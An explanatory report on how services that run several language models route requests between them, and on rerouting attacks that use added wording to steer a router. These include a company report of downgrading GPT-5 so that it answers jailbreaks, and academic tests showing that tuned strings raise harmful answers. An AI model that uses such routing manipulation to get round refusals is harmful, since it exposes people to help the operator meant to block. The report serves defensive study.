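# Content-blind routing and universal safety filters for services that run several language models

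## Why does one service run several models, and how does it choose between them?

Many chatbots and coding assistants run several large language models behind a single interface, and a component called a router decides which model answers each request. The router often chooses based on the text of the request. If the wording can steer that choice, a user may be able to reach a model that refuses less than the one the operator intended. Content-blind routing and universal safety filters are two proposed defences against this.

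A tier is one of the models, or model settings, that a service divides its requests among. Most research deals with two tiers, a strong model and a weak model that is less capable but cheaper. "Strong" and "weak" describe capability and price, not safety.

### What an answer costs

Operators mix model tiers mainly to save money. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it takes in. *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list for developers, put GPT-6.2 Astra at four times the price of GPT-6.2 Sol in late 2026. OpenAI's rate card for its Work and Codex products adds two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. The last column below shows the calculated cost of a million requests of 1,000 tokens each, with 500-token answers.

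| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | A million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $28,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $7,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | $3,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $350 |

So the same traffic costs eighty times as much on Astra as on Luna. The ratio between real bills will differ, since models write answers of different lengths. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found a similar gap among the commercial models of that time, with fees that differed by two orders of magnitude.

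For many requests, a more expensive model gives little improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, and reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. That figure comes from the company selling the models, but academic tests also show the general pattern and its limits. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the strong model and the open model Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one. On 100 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, GPT-4o scored 73 and Mixtral scored 60. On 100 school maths problems, GPT-4o scored 58 and Mixtral scored 14. Using the weak model would lose some right answers on the general-knowledge questions but most of them on the maths problems, which is why operators want to look at a request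 before choosing a model.

Services also keep several models because some answer faster than others and some may be better at particular tasks. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) makes the point about tasks and lists companies that sell routing as a service (Unify, Martian and NotDiamond). A developer changes a few lines of code, and the routing company then picks the model.

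### A score, a threshold, a decision

Suppose a service has one strong model and one weak one. A small classifier reads each request and gives it a score. The router sends the request to the strong model if the score reaches a threshold the operator has fixed in advance, and to the weak model otherwise. It makes this choice before either large model runs. The classifier has to be cheap because, as Shafran and colleagues point out, an expensive one would reduce the savings from routing.

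In the most common design the number is an estimate of the chance that the strong model would give the better answer. Write *q* for the request, *M*<sub>s</sub> and *M*<sub>w</sub> for the strong and the weak model, and α for the threshold, which lies between 0 and 1. The rule is then:

$$R_\alpha(q) = \begin{cases} M_s & \text{if } P(M_s \mid q) \ge \alpha \\ M_w & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

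A higher α sends more requests to the weak model and lowers the bill.

It is tempting to read α as a standard of proof, with 0.5 as the natural value. In practice it works as a budget control. The operator gathers a sample of typical requests, runs the classifier on each, and sorts the scores. To send half the traffic to each model, the operator sets α to the median score. To send only a fifth to the strong model, the operator picks the score that just the top fifth reach. Zhang and colleagues used the median throughout. These are the values it took for four routers on three sets of test questions (GSM8K is the school maths, MT-Bench a set of open-ended questions):

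| Router | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | 0.224 | 0.229 | 0.221 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.245 | 0.262 | 0.160 |
| BERT classifier | 0.587 | 0.552 | 0.506 |
| LLM scorer | 0.203 | 0.336 | 0.113 |

With matrix factorisation, the router sends a maths problem to the strong model once it estimates that model's chance of giving the better answer at slightly above one in four. This threshold is the middle of the scores and doesn't indicate high confidence in the strong model.

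A threshold controls the split between models only while users send roughly the kind of traffic the operator calibrated it on. Suppose an operator calibrates the LLM scorer on MMLU, which gives a threshold of 0.203, and users then start sending school maths problems. Half of those problems score 0.336 or more, so over half now go to the strong model and the bill rises. With MT-Bench questions, fewer would go to the strong model and the bill would fall. Several research groups have also asked whether a user could shift the score on purpose.

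### Four routers

The four routers in the table come from *RouteLLM* (2024), by Ong and colleagues, and much of the research on attacking and defending routers uses them. They learn from human preferences. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), the training data consisted of 80,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for one, plus 120,000 synthetic examples. Each router uses a different method to turn those votes into a probability for a new request.

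Similarity-weighted ranking requires no training. It turns the new request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another, and measures its similarity *S* to each past request. Each past vote then gets the weight γ<sup>1+*S*</sup>. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing* (2025) reuses the method with γ set to 10, so a vote on a past request with similarity 1 counts ten times as much as a vote on one with similarity 0. The router then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from pairwise results, to the weighted votes. This gives the strong and weak models strengths ξ<sub>s</sub> and ξ<sub>w</sub>, and the strong model's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e<sup>ξ<sub>w</sub>−ξ<sub>s</sub></sup>). The weighting is mild enough that dissimilar requests keep considerable influence, which may explain why this router's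 medians barely change between tests.

Matrix factorisation comes from recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will like from a sparse record of what other customers liked. Here requests replace customers, and models replace products. The method assumes that a few hidden traits explain most of the pattern in the votes, learns those traits, and can then score any model on a new request. The router subtracts the weak model's score from the strong model's and converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the scores are equal.

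The third router is a version of BERT, a small text-classification model from 2018, that the researchers trained further on the votes. It outputs the probabilities of a win by the strong model, a tie, and a win by the weak model, and uses the first as its score. For example, outputs of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give a score of 0.4.

The LLM scorer, Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, is the largest of the four. It predicts how the weak model's answer would rate on a scale from 1 to 5. Its score is the probability of a rating below 4, so a higher score means the weak model is less likely to be good enough.

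All four routers use only the text of the request. They are also rather old: they were trained to choose between GPT-4 and Mixtral. Results about them apply to a commercial router of 2026 only to the extent that it works in a similar way, and owners seldom disclose how their routers work.

### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade runs a weaker model first and decides whether to use a stronger one after checking the answer. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) describes the two-model case. A decision component examines the weak model's answer, together with other data that model produced, and accepts or rejects it. If it rejects the answer, the strong model answers the same question from scratch. If *C*<sub>w</sub>, *C*<sub>d</sub> and *C*<sub>s</sub> are the costs of the weak model, the decision and the strong model,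 and *r* is the share of answers the decision component rejects, the average cost per request is *C*<sub>w</sub> + *C*<sub>d</sub> + *r* · *C*<sub>s</sub>.

A cascade can judge answers in several ways. Chen and colleagues built the first cascade for commercial models. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), their judge is a small trained model that estimates the quality of an answer, and the cascade stops when the estimate reaches a threshold. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes later variants. In AutoMix, the system checks its own answer. Agreement-Based Cascading checks whether several answers to the same question agree, which requires no training.

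*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* notes the drawback that each time a request escalates, the service pays for a full run of the strong model on top of the wasted first attempt. This matters less when the price gap between the two models is larger. At the prices above, and leaving out the cost of judging, a million requests that start on Sol and escalate half the time to Astra cost $21,000, against $17,500 for a router that splits them evenly in advance. If they start on Luna instead, the costs are $14,350 and $14,175, a negligible difference.

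In a cascade, the user's wording affects routing indirectly. It shapes the weak model's answer, and the cascade uses that answer, rather than a direct classification of the request, to decide whether to pass the request to a stronger model.

Engineers also use the word "routing" for how a mixture-of-experts model selects components within a single model for each token. This kind of routing doesn't affect which tier answers.

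### The router in ChatGPT

The best-known router arrived with GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August 2025. 9to5Mac calls automatic routing the model's defining feature, which let ChatGPT answer quickly or reason more deeply, depending on the request. According to TidBITS's *GPT-5 Reduces the Need to Choose Models in ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT analyses the prompt, then chooses among several models of different sizes and abilities. Paying users could override the router and select the slower GPT-5 Thinking.

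Over the following year, OpenAI gave users back much of the choice. It first added a manual switch between Auto, Fast and Thinking, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most users to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025) reported that routing continued in November 2025 under the name GPT-5.1 Auto. By GPT-5.4, the menu offered Instant, Thinking and Pro, and The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reported that the old Auto function was under a "Configure" option.

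OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes two ways the service switched between models in 2026. If a user selected Instant, it could pass a more complex task to Thinking, though a setting turned this off. The service also switched models based on the number of messages, regardless of their content. After 160 messages in three hours, it moved Plus and Go subscribers to a smaller "mini" model until their allowance came back.

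On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give no reason for the change, but say that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". This is an example of safety routing, in which a service reads requests and sends risky ones to a model that the operator judges better able to handle them.

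The user's subscription and chosen setting now mostly determine which model they get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-6 Sol for paying users at every thinking level from Instant to Extra High, with GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra, above that for eligible plans. Free and Go users get a Luna model, which the release notes call GPT-6 Luna and the help page still calls GPT-5.6 Luna. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking. Plan and remaining allowance are metadata, meaning facts about a request other than its text, as are account, region and time.

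Some routing still depends on reading the request. On the Business plan, ChatGPT can add reasoning automatically while Instant is selected, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. For large organisations and universities, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, ChatGPT does not step up from Instant automatically except in workspaces with specialised medical routing, though older models may still route requests for safety or personal finance.

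Other companies have done the opposite. In June 2026, GitHub extended an automatic mode to all plans of its Copilot Chat assistant on its website and mobile app. According to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026), the mode chooses a model based on the request's complexity and which models are currently available, within the limits of the user's plan and policies.

### Refusals inside the model, filters outside it

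Switching tiers can change which requests are refused, as well as price and quality. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Each model's refusals depend on its own parameters, so another model may be more or less strict. A jailbreak is a request worded to get help that a model's developer trained it to refuse.

A filter is a separate program, often a small model itself, that checks the request before it reaches the main model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and can block either. The operator may attach it to one tier or to all of them. Many services combine filters with safety training. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "protections trained into the model" alongside real-time checks and monitoring.

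A router that chooses a model by reading the request also determines, as a side effect, which trained refusals apply. Under content-blind routing, the operator chooses the tier by a rule that gives the same result whatever the user writes. A universal safety filter is a check outside the models that applies the same rules to every tier's traffic.

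## Can the wording of a request decide which model answers it?

The wording of a request can decide which model answers it, in the sense that companies build routers to respond to wording. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT's router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and the user's explicit intent, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). It was designed to let users influence the choice by describing the kind of answer they wanted.

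The harder question is whether someone can add words to a harmful request that move it from a model that would refuse to one that would answer. This is one kind of rerouting attack, in which added wording makes the router pick a tier it would not otherwise have picked. Moving a request from the strong model to the weak one is a downgrade, and the reverse is an upgrade. Twelve days after GPT-5's launch, a security company claimed to have downgraded harmful requests on ChatGPT. Academic groups have measured downgrades and upgrades on other routers under much better controlled conditions.

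### The PROMISQROUTE report

Adversa AI's *PROMISQROUTE*, which the company released on 19 August 2025, compares prompt-reading routers to an old flaw in web applications called server-side request forgery (SSRF). A server with this flaw fetches whatever address a user supplies, so an outsider can make it fetch pages from an internal network that the outsider couldn't reach directly. Adversa AI argues that a router makes the same mistake when untrusted text determines where a request goes. It writes the router as a function

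$$R: P \times C \to M$$

where *P* is the user's prompt, *C* is context such as the account key, region and subscription tier, and *M* is the set of models. The attacker controls *P*, and the attack works through *P*.

The two defences follow from this. One is to drop *P* from the function, so that only the context decides which model answers. Adversa AI calls this "cryptographic routing", and it amounts to content-blind routing. The other is to put one universal safety filter on every model, so that an attacker gains less from a downgrade. In SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability*, Adversa AI's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, described the options more loosely as a guardrail in front of the router, safer models throughout, or ideally both.

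The evidence is a set of screenshots of ChatGPT conversations. The team first tried a favourite jailbreak on GPT-5, and it worked, which surprised them because recent reasoning models had begun to refuse it. An easier question and a request that named an older model, GPT-4o, also worked.

The most informative comparison used a longer jailbreak that GPT-5 refused in its default mode. The team then added a short preface written to make the router choose a smaller model, and ChatGPT complied almost at once. When they selected GPT-5 Thinking by hand, it refused after nearly a minute. A final screenshot shows that a simpler preface also worked.

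None of the screenshots shows which model answered. Adversa AI partly concedes this, writing that it has no guarantee GPT-4o answered the request that named GPT-4o, and that a smaller GPT-5 model may have answered instead. The company treats the speed of the later reply as proof that a much smaller model had taken over. It doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate for any of the prompts.

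Other parts of the report go further than its tests. It says the router was reverse-engineered, but a few paragraphs later describes the router's workings as an assumption. It gives the router's decision time as nanoseconds in one place, microseconds in another and 10 to 50 milliseconds in a third. It extends the claim to Anthropic and Google without showing a test of either company's service. It also lists two more elaborate kinds of attack, in which the prompt contains false technical details, but shows no results for them.

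### What else could explain the screenshots

The same model may have answered every time while reasoning less. Adversa AI's list of the models behind ChatGPT includes "GPT-5 (minimal)", "GPT-5 (medium)" and "GPT-5 (high)", which look like settings of a single model. A preface that led ChatGPT to choose the minimal setting would produce a fast answer and perhaps a weaker refusal, with no older or smaller model involved. This would still be a downgrade as defined here, since a tier can be a setting. But it would contradict the headline claim that GPT-5 hands requests to older models, and it might need a different remedy.

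The preface may also have worked as a jailbreak itself, since jailbreaks work through wording too. GPT-5 was vulnerable to jailbreaks. United Nations University's *AI Social Engineering* recounts that two other security firms, SPLX and NeuralTrust, used various techniques to get past its safeguards within a day of launch. Adversa AI's first screenshot also shows a jailbreak succeeding without a preface.

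Chance is a third possibility. Chat services normally pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. The team suspected that several models were answering because the replies varied too much "for a deterministic model", but this randomness could also make one model's replies vary. If ChatGPT answered the long jailbreak half the time, with or without the preface, a single trial of each version would have a one in four chance of producing a refusal without the preface and an answer with it.

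A fairly simple experiment could have distinguished between these explanations. The team tested the default mode with and without the preface, and then the Thinking model. They did not show how a manually selected fast model responded to the same jailbreak with and without the preface. If the fast model had complied without the preface, routing would be the likely cause. If it had complied only with the preface, the preface itself would have been breaking the refusal. Repeating each test a few dozen times would have accounted for chance. OpenAI added a manual Fast setting to ChatGPT after the launch, which would have made this test possible.

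The claim may still be true. A router that uses the user's stated intent could well respond to such a preface, and the long wait before the Thinking model's refusal is consistent with the other replies coming from a lighter setting. The screenshots make a downgrade on ChatGPT plausible, but they don't show how often it happened or which tier it reached.

### The savings estimate

Adversa AI also says that companies build routers that read prompts to save money. It puts OpenAI's savings from routing at $1.86 billion a year. SecurityWeek repeated the figure, as did Zhang and colleagues in the introduction to their study of router attacks.

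The calculation assumes a billion requests a day, and its totals imply 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens for each. If GPT-5 answered all of them at its highest setting, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the bill would be $6.25 million a day, or $2.28 billion a year. The report then assumes a mix of models and settings and puts the cost of the mix at $0.85 million to $1.2 million a day. Its own shares and prices give a lower figure:

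| Model or setting | Assumed share | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 65% | $0.05 / $0.40 | $162,500 |
| GPT-5 nano | 22% | $0.10 / $0.75 | $104,500 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10% | $0.40 / $3.00 | $190,000 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 2.5% | $0.80 / $6.00 | $95,000 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.5% | $1.25 / $10.00 | $31,250 |
| Total | 100% | | $583,250 |

At $583,250 a day, the mix costs about $213 million a year and saves $2.07 billion. The arithmetic error therefore makes the published saving too small.

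The inputs are a bigger problem, because Adversa AI estimated the shares itself and labels two of the prices as estimates. If minimal, medium and high are settings of one model and carry the same price per token, the mix costs about $4.5 million a day and the saving shrinks to roughly $620 million a year. The calculation also assumes 500 output tokens at every setting, but a model writes many more when it reasons at length, and counting them would push the saving back up. All the prices are also what OpenAI charges its customers, whereas routing saves OpenAI computing costs, which it doesn't publish. Adversa AI rightly warns readers not to take the figures as ground truth. The estimate supports the general point that routing saves a large operator a lot of money, but it doesn't establish how much.

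### Who gains from steering a router

Zhang and colleagues sort rerouting attacks by what the attacker wants. In cost escalation, the attacker pushes simple requests to the strong model to raise the operator's bill. In quality hijacking, the attacker pushes hard requests to the weak model so that users get worse answers. In safety bypass, the attacker sends a harmful request to a model less likely to refuse it.

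Only safety bypass gives an ordinary user a way around a refusal. For the other two aims, Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts other people's requests and adds words to them. That is a demanding assumption, because someone with that access can usually do more harm than changing which model answers.

Shafran and colleagues describe a more ordinary motive for an upgrade, which they call arbitrage. Suppose an application's operator charges users one cent per request and uses a router to send most requests to a cheap model. At the late-2026 prices above, a typical request to GPT-6.2 Astra costs 2.8 cents. A user who can get every request routed to Astra receives 2.8 cents' worth of service for one cent, and the operator pays the difference.

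They also give the problem a formal definition. The operator has a policy about how the models should share the work, for example that the strong model may answer at most a fraction ε of requests. With *n* requests, and *i*<sub>j</sub> standing for the model that answers request *j*, the policy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(i_j = s) \le \varepsilon$$

where the indicator counts 1 each time the strong model *s* answers. The system has what Shafran and colleagues call control plane integrity if no choice of wording can make it break the policy. Under this definition a router may read requests, and wording may affect individual decisions, as long as users can't push the whole pattern outside what the operator intended. The example policy concerns money, though. A downgrade never breaks it, since sending harmful requests to the weak model lowers the share that goes to the strong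 one. An operator worried about safety would need a different policy, and the paper leaves attacks on safety to future work.

### Pushing requests up to the strong model

Shafran and colleagues attacked the four RouteLLM routers described earlier. They set each threshold so that about half of the requests would go to the strong model, then used an automated search to find short, gibberish-like strings of tokens that raised a router's score. They found ten strings for each router and added each one, unchanged, to 72 MT-Bench questions, 100 MMLU questions and 100 GSM8K maths problems. They also ran the search in reverse to look for strings that lowered the score. The table gives the average share of requests that changed model in the intended direction for MT-Bench, MMLU and GSM8K, in that order.

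| Router | Weak-model requests upgraded | Strong-model requests downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | 100%, 90%, 98% | 24%, 9%, 48% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100%, 78%, 100% | 67%, 77%, 78% |
| BERT classifier | 100%, 100%, 100% | 29%, 50%, 80% |
| LLM scorer | 73%, 95%, 94% | 1%, 5%, 4% |

The upgrades worked almost everywhere. In the worst case for the attacker, 73% of the requests that would have gone to the weak model went to the strong one instead, and no request moved from the strong model to the weak one. The attacker can therefore add the string to any request without guessing how the router would have treated it.

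Users also got better answers where the strong model was clearly better. In the main tests, the strong model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and the weak one was a compressed version of Mixtral. Accuracy on the maths problems rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. With a version of GPT-4 as the strong model, it rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. The gibberish rarely disrupted the responses. Occasionally a response included a comment that part of the question looked like a jumble of characters, but still answered the question.

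These results assume an attacker who can see the target router's scores, and few outsiders can. Shafran and colleagues therefore also tested strings tuned on one router on the other three. The average upgrade rate fell from 94% to 70%. On the MMLU questions it averaged 57%, with individual pairings ranging from 16% to 82%. An attacker who can tune strings on a similar router therefore has a fair chance against one they can't inspect, but no guarantee of success. All four routers were trained on much the same data, which probably helped the strings to transfer.

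In late 2024 the team tested the same strings on commercial routing services, using the 72 MT-Bench questions. This test was more realistic because the researchers knew nothing about the routers' internals. The results varied widely between companies.

On Unify, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one, the average upgrade rate was between 79% and 91%, depending on which open router the strings came from. The bill for the questions rose from 13 cents to between 21 and 23 cents. On NotDiamond, the upgrade rate was only 15% to 21%. However, NotDiamond already sent 82% of ordinary questions to GPT-4o, so only about 13 questions were left to upgrade, and the strings upgraded two or three of them. A test with OpenAI's o1-mini in place of GPT-4o gave better evidence that NotDiamond's router was more resistant to the strings, because 46% of ordinary questions went to the weak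 model and the upgrade rate was still only 13% to 16%.

OpenRouter normally sent 96% of the questions to a Llama model and the rest to GPT-4o. With nine of the 40 strings, it sent every question to GPT-4o, which raised the cost from 3 cents to 25. The other strings had no effect. Shafran and colleagues could not explain the difference, because OpenRouter published little about how its router worked. They dropped a fourth service, Martian, because it seemed to use the same model whatever list of models they gave it.

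These are the only tests described here in which outside researchers changed the choices of commercial routers, and in all of them the aim was to reach a stronger model. They show that wording can control a commercial router, but not that anyone used it to reach a model with weaker refusals.

### Why pushing them down is harder

The attacks in the right-hand column of the table were much less effective than those in the left, even though the attacker had the same access to the scores. On the LLM scorer, attempted downgrades mostly backfired. They moved at most 5% of the strong model's requests to the weak model, but moved between 21% and 55% of the weak model's requests to the strong one.

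Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model, and found the same imbalance. Upgrades succeeded in most settings, but downgrades succeeded less than 60% of the time in most cases. On the LLM scorer, some downgrade attempts again increased the number of requests sent to the strong model.

Zhang and colleagues argue that extra text makes a request look harder, especially when it contains rare words. These routers send harder requests to stronger models, so adding text to get a weaker model tends to have the opposite effect. To examine the mechanism, they took about 1,100 requests that the routers consistently rated as simple and a similar number rated as complex, and added the upgrading strings. They then examined the LLM scorer's internal values just before it produced its rating. The altered requests formed a tight cluster, well away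 from the ordinary simple requests and closer to the complex ones.

When Shafran and colleagues added random tokens to questions, without searching for effective ones, the similarity router sent 97% of the weak model's MT-Bench questions to the strong model, and the BERT classifier sent 62%. The effect was much smaller elsewhere, such as 6% for the matrix factorisation router on MMLU. So even untuned gibberish tends to raise a router's score, and a string meant to downgrade a request has to overcome that.

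The explanation covers only part of the pattern. Matrix factorisation was the easiest router to push towards the weak model in both studies, but on MMLU it was the hardest to push towards the strong model with strings tuned on its scores. Zhang and colleagues found maths problems the easiest requests to downgrade, and suggest that hard requests are generally more vulnerable. With matrix factorisation, they moved 94.8% of the strong model's maths problems to the weak model, and the system's score on the test fell from 38 to 15.1. The weak model alone scored 14, so the attack removed nearly all the benefit of the strong model.

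The downgrading strings for the similarity router lowered the estimated chance of the strong model winning by less than one percentage point on average. They still moved 71.4% of the strong model's maths problems to the weak model, because this router's scores are so close together that a slight drop puts many of them below the threshold.

### Harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues then tested safety bypass directly. They wrote each of 50 harmful questions in five forms, one direct and four using known jailbreak methods, for a total of 250 prompts. They set each router's threshold at the median score for these prompts, so half went to each model before any attack. An automated classifier judged whether each reply was harmful.

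They compared two main kinds of added text. One was gibberish tuned on a router's scores, as before, and the other was readable text that GPT-4o wrote for an attacker without access to the router. The table shows how each affected the share of strong-model prompts that were downgraded and the share of all prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Router | Harmful answers, no attack | Downgraded by tuned string | Harmful answers | Downgraded by readable text | Harmful answers |
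|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 92.4% | 73.4% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| Similarity ranking | 45.2% | 44.8% | 58.9% | 10.2% | 46.7% |
| BERT classifier | 45.2% | 23.4% | 52.4% | 13.5% | 47.3% |
| LLM scorer | 40.4% | 8.7% | 39.5% | 35.8% | 50.8% |

In the worst case, the number of harmful answers rose from 107 to about 184 out of 250. The tuned strings failed on the LLM scorer. A third method, which used the router's internal parameters, also failed there, leaving the harmful share at 39.0%. The readable text did better on this scorer, probably because it contained fewer rare words.

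Unlike the ChatGPT screenshots, these figures make it possible to separate the effect of routing from any effect of the added words on the models. GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral alone to 76.0%. If the added text did nothing except change which model answered, and *w* is the share of prompts that reached Mixtral, the overall percentage should be close to

$$J = 76.0\,w + 10.4\,(1-w)$$

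With matrix factorisation, the tuned strings sent 96.2% of prompts to Mixtral. For that rate, the formula gives a harmful share of 73.5%, and the study measured 73.4%. The readable text sent 81.3% there, for which the formula gives 63.7%, the same as the measured value. Every other result is within four percentage points of the formula. So the rise seems to come from routing, and the added words themselves had little effect on refusals. The formula also implies that rerouting alone can't raise the harmful share much above 76% with this pair of models, and wouldn't raise it at all if the weak model refused as often as the strong one.

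Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at the median score for harmful prompts, so half of them would reach GPT-4o before the attack. A real operator would set it on ordinary traffic. The median harmful prompt scored 0.103 on matrix factorisation and 0.419 on the BERT classifier, below the medians for all three ordinary test sets in the earlier table (the lowest were 0.160 and 0.506). If an operator had set the threshold at the median of any of those sets, at least half of the harmful prompts, and probably many more, would have gone to the weak model without any attack.

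*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* found the same tendency in a broader test of three preference-trained routers and two commercial ones. Without any added words to steer it, a BERT-based router sent all coding and maths requests, even easy ones, to the most powerful model and sent jailbreak attempts to weaker models. Such a router chooses a model by how difficult the request looks, and a harmful request need not look difficult. For these routers, a deliberate downgrade may therefore make less difference than the table suggests, because the ordinary routing rule already sends many harmful requests to the model that refuses least.

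Short, readable harmful requests were easier to reroute than long ones built from templates, perhaps because a few added words have less effect in a long text. The routing of prompts from one template method hardly changed on the similarity router and the BERT classifier. Adversa AI's main example on ChatGPT was a long, complex jailbreak. Judging by these academic tests, such a prompt should be hard to reroute, but ChatGPT's router may have worked quite differently.

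The 250 prompts come from only 50 questions, and the study used one pair of models, both now old. The study is good evidence that a downgrade can weaken a system's refusals and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the router. It gives little idea of how often this happens on any commercial service.

### Can an ordinary sentence do it?

The academic work and the ChatGPT report appear to conflict. Shafran and colleagues tried plain English as well as gibberish. They wrote two instructions asking the router to treat the request as complex, and had two chatbots write two more. They concluded that this worked poorly, whereas Adversa AI claims that a sentence or two of plain English was enough on ChatGPT.

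Instructions written as plain sentences often changed the routers' choices substantially, but frequently in the wrong direction, because the routers responded to the wording but not to its meaning. With the matrix factorisation router, none of the four instructions upgraded any request in the three test sets, and on the maths problems all four sent every one of the strong model's requests to the weak model. With the BERT classifier, one instruction upgraded nearly everything, while another downgraded 95% of the strong model's maths problems and upgraded none of the weak model's.

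Shafran and colleagues showed that plain instructions are an unreliable way to obtain an upgrade, but several of their instructions accidentally caused large downgrades. Readable text also raised the share of harmful answers on all four routers that Zhang and colleagues tested, though only by about two percentage points or less on the similarity router and the BERT classifier. These increases probably somewhat overstate what an attacker without access to the target router could achieve, because GPT-4o wrote the text after seeing example requests that the researchers had picked using scores from the same four routers. Such an attacker would have to pick examples using other routers.

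ChatGPT's router also differed from the ones in these studies because OpenAI designed it to consider what users said they wanted, while the RouteLLM routers weren't designed to take instructions. A plain sentence would probably work better on a router like ChatGPT's, and its effect would probably match its meaning more closely. This makes the claim about ChatGPT more believable than the failure of plain instructions on RouteLLM might suggest, but it is still only an inference from the router's design.

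An independent replication would settle much of this, but none seems to have appeared. SecurityWeek's account relies on the company's findings and quotations from Polyakov, and includes no separate test or reply from OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues present the ChatGPT case as a real-world example of safety bypass, but they ran their own experiments only on the RouteLLM routers. Repeating the original experiment may no longer be possible because OpenAI has since replaced the models involved and cut back ChatGPT's automatic switching. A useful test today would need a service that still routes by reading requests and records which model gave each answer.

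## Is the cheaper model the less safe one?

A downgrade weakens safety only if the weak model gives harmful help that the strong model would have refused. The two models that Zhang and colleagues tested differed widely in this respect. The large and small models that OpenAI and Anthropic sold side by side in 2025 and 2026 mostly refused at similar rates, at least in the companies' own tests. Safety also depends on what each model can do. If a strong model can carry out a cyberattack and a weak one can't, the weak model may be the safer place to send the request, even if it refuses less often.

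### GPT-4o and Mixtral

On the same 250 prompts, Mixtral gave harmful answers 76% of the time and GPT-4o 10.4%. This gap accounts for nearly all the extra harm from rerouting in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so it matters whether other pairs of models have a similar gap.

The researchers kept Mixtral from the RouteLLM routers' original pair but replaced GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, with GPT-4o, which did about as well on their benchmarks and cost less. They didn't choose the pair to represent a typical service. The two models come from different developers, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, and each developer decided for itself what its model should refuse.

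The study also tested another OpenAI model, GPT-4-1106-preview, which gave harmful answers to 14% of the same prompts. That is nine more prompts than GPT-4o, the cheaper of the two, though the difference could be chance. So OpenAI's cheaper model was no less safe than its more expensive one, while Mistral AI's model was five to seven times as likely as either to give a harmful answer. The gap between the two companies' models probably has more to do with who trained them than with what they cost.

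The set-up may also have widened the gap. The researchers reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's API but ran Mixtral on their own hardware. If OpenAI screened any of that traffic, the screening would have lowered GPT-4o's figure, and Mixtral had no similar protection.

Still, some operators use models from more than one developer. Unify, one of the commercial services that Shafran and colleagues attacked, could route between these two models. Such an operator could have a gap this large and would need to test its own models to find out.

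### Large and small models from one developer

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish a system card with each major release, describing the model's capabilities and the results of safety tests. Several cards give results for the same prompts on models of different sizes. The GPT-5.6 figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the figures for older Claude models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5. The figures for newer Claude models come from summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026). Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the model refused or otherwise avoided giving harmful help, so higher is better.

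| Test | Large model | Medium model | Small model | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, difficult prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 93.4 | GPT-5.6 Terra: 95.2 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 94.0 | OpenAI |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, difficult prompts | Sol: 98.7 | Terra: 99.0 | Luna: 99.3 | OpenAI |
| Gore, difficult prompts | Sol: 70.8 | Terra: 60.0 | Luna: 58.5 | OpenAI |
| Single harmful requests, default mode | Opus 4.1: 98.45 | Sonnet 4.5: 99.16 | Haiku 4.5: 99.40 | Anthropic |
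| Single harmful requests, extended thinking | Opus 4.1: 99.06 | Sonnet 4.5: 99.43 | Haiku 4.5: 99.36 | Anthropic |
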